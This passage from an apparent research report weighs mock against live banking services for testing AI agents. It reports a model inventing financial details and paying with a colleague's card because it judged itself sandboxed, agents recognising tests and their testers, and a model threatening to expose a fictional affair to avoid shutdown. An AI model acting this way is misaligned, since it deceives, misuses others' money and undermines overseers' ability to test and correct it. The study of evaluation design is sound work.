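Models sometimes make this mistake in ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though the work was real. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake. That is sensible if evaluators use the behaviour as evidence of what a model is willing to do in some circumstances, not to estimate how often it will do it.

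### False details on mock websites

Anthropic found behaviour in its training records much like what a mock bank would test. On some imitation websites, Mythos 5 guessed card numbers and security codes or put invented personal and financial information on application forms. In one task, it had no card of its own and paid for a ticket with a colleague's. It noted that this might be financial misuse, but went ahead because it was in a sandbox.

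Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour of this kind as harmless in a simulation in only about 0.025% of its training episodes. Many of these episodes involved tasks with no working solution, and Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of those tasks. But the model was right that the websites were fake, so it is hard to tell whether it would behave the same way on real ones. An evaluator who sees an agent give false details to a mock bank would have the same difficulty telling whether it would lie to a real one.

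Anthropic suggests that models may treat unclear situations as simulations because so much of their training takes place in them. Using a real bank's website might not prevent this, since an agent that has practised on hundreds of imitation websites could treat the real one as another imitation.

### Making a simulation believable

Earlier work at AISI shows that simulations of ordinary tasks can be very convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used records of staff working with Claude Code, a programming agent. The researchers summarised the real tasks, reran them in a simulation and showed models one real and one simulated session at a time. Most models identified the simulated session less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best managed 62%.

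The same models could still recognise scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an unrealistic tool response, from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable if people rarely give models similar tasks in real use.

Evaluators could apply this method to finance by recording consenting employees as they use agents to pay invoices or update an address, then rebuilding those tasks on a mock bank. These tasks might look ordinary to an agent. But a request to open an account for a person who doesn't exist would look just as odd on a live service as on a mock one.

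Using a live service also leaves the agent's own surroundings unchanged. In April 2026, UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide who was running it. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the agent still identified the organisation testing it and one of the people running it, and worked out when the institute had done some of its research. An agent like this could visit a real bank's website and still know that an AI testing body had sent it there.

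Testing has also moved further from live conditions since the July incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. This is clearly safer for outsiders, but it means evidence about how agents treat real services will increasingly come from simulations and accidents.

### Are tests of single steps enough?

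Supporters of component tests, which measure one step at a time, argue that evaluators mainly need early warning. If an agent can fill in the forms, manage money and set up a copy of itself on a rented server, its developer can assume that it will eventually get past an identity check. This assumption may overstate the danger, but it is a cautious basis for choosing safeguards and doesn't burden bank staff. If the agent can't do one of the other necessary steps, whether it can pass the identity check hardly matters.

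A similar argument comes up over scheming evaluations, which test whether models will secretly misbehave. In *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, from the news site Transformer, defenders say that artificial scenarios show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if they don't prove it would do so in real use. In one famous test, a model threatened to reveal a fictional person's affair to avoid being shut down. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said the researchers closed off the model's other options, for example by telling it that the chief executive was on a plane. A mock bank with no honest way to pay would produce the same kind of evidence.

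Critics reply that people soon forget such qualifications. Transformer describes an AISI report that criticised many scheming evaluations for lacking control conditions and for exaggerated interpretations. A mock that produces a rate of 77% when the true rate is 7.7% is open to the same criticism. The error can also cost money, because a developer might spend months making its agent worse at filling in forms when a stronger selfie check would have helped more.

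Component tests can also make an agent look less capable than it is if they leave out staff mistakes like the ones that helped GAO's fictitious applicants get insurance.

Looking at each step separately can also hide rapid progress. If an agent's pass rate on each of five steps rises from 50% to 80%, its chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 33%. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a similar pattern in hacking tests, with continued improvement on individual exercises and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. An evaluator could anticipate such a jump by multiplying the pass rates for each step, as long as each rate came from attempts that had passed the earlier steps.

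Component tests are enough to show that an agent lacks a necessary skill, or to justify precautions against one that has it, but not to show that banks would keep a skilled agent out. A developer that wants to rely on identity checks as a safeguard needs evidence from real checks.

### Which questions need a live service?

Mock services are better for finding out whether an agent can follow a long form, what it does after a refusal, or whether a new model is more capable than the last. Answering these questions takes many identical runs, which a real bank can't provide. Mocks are also right for testing whether an agent will lie under pressure, using several versions that differ in how real the bank seems and whether the agent has permission.

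The evaluator needs real checks to learn whether a bank's software would flag the agent, whether a vendor would accept its documents and what a reviewer would decide. The bank or vendor can agree to these checks in advance and stop the process before an account opens. Part of this may be possible without a live agent. The evaluator could record the agent's clicks and typing on a mock, and the bank could run the recording through its own fraud software. This would miss checks that adapt to the applicant during the application, but it would take up none of the bank reviewers' time.

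Only monitoring over time requires a working account for weeks or months. With an honestly opened account, an evaluator can see how the bank responds to an agent's payments, but not how long an account in a false name would last. A US bank would probably need its regulator's permission to test that.

No option reliably shows what an agent would do if it believed it was dealing with a real bank and wasn't being tested. Even in an unannounced live test, the agent might recognize the test from the task or the sandbox. Records of agents doing ordinary paid work may be more useful. Some agents already handle real invoices and accounts with their users' permission, and a developer with access to those records could count how often agents invent missing details when filling in forms.
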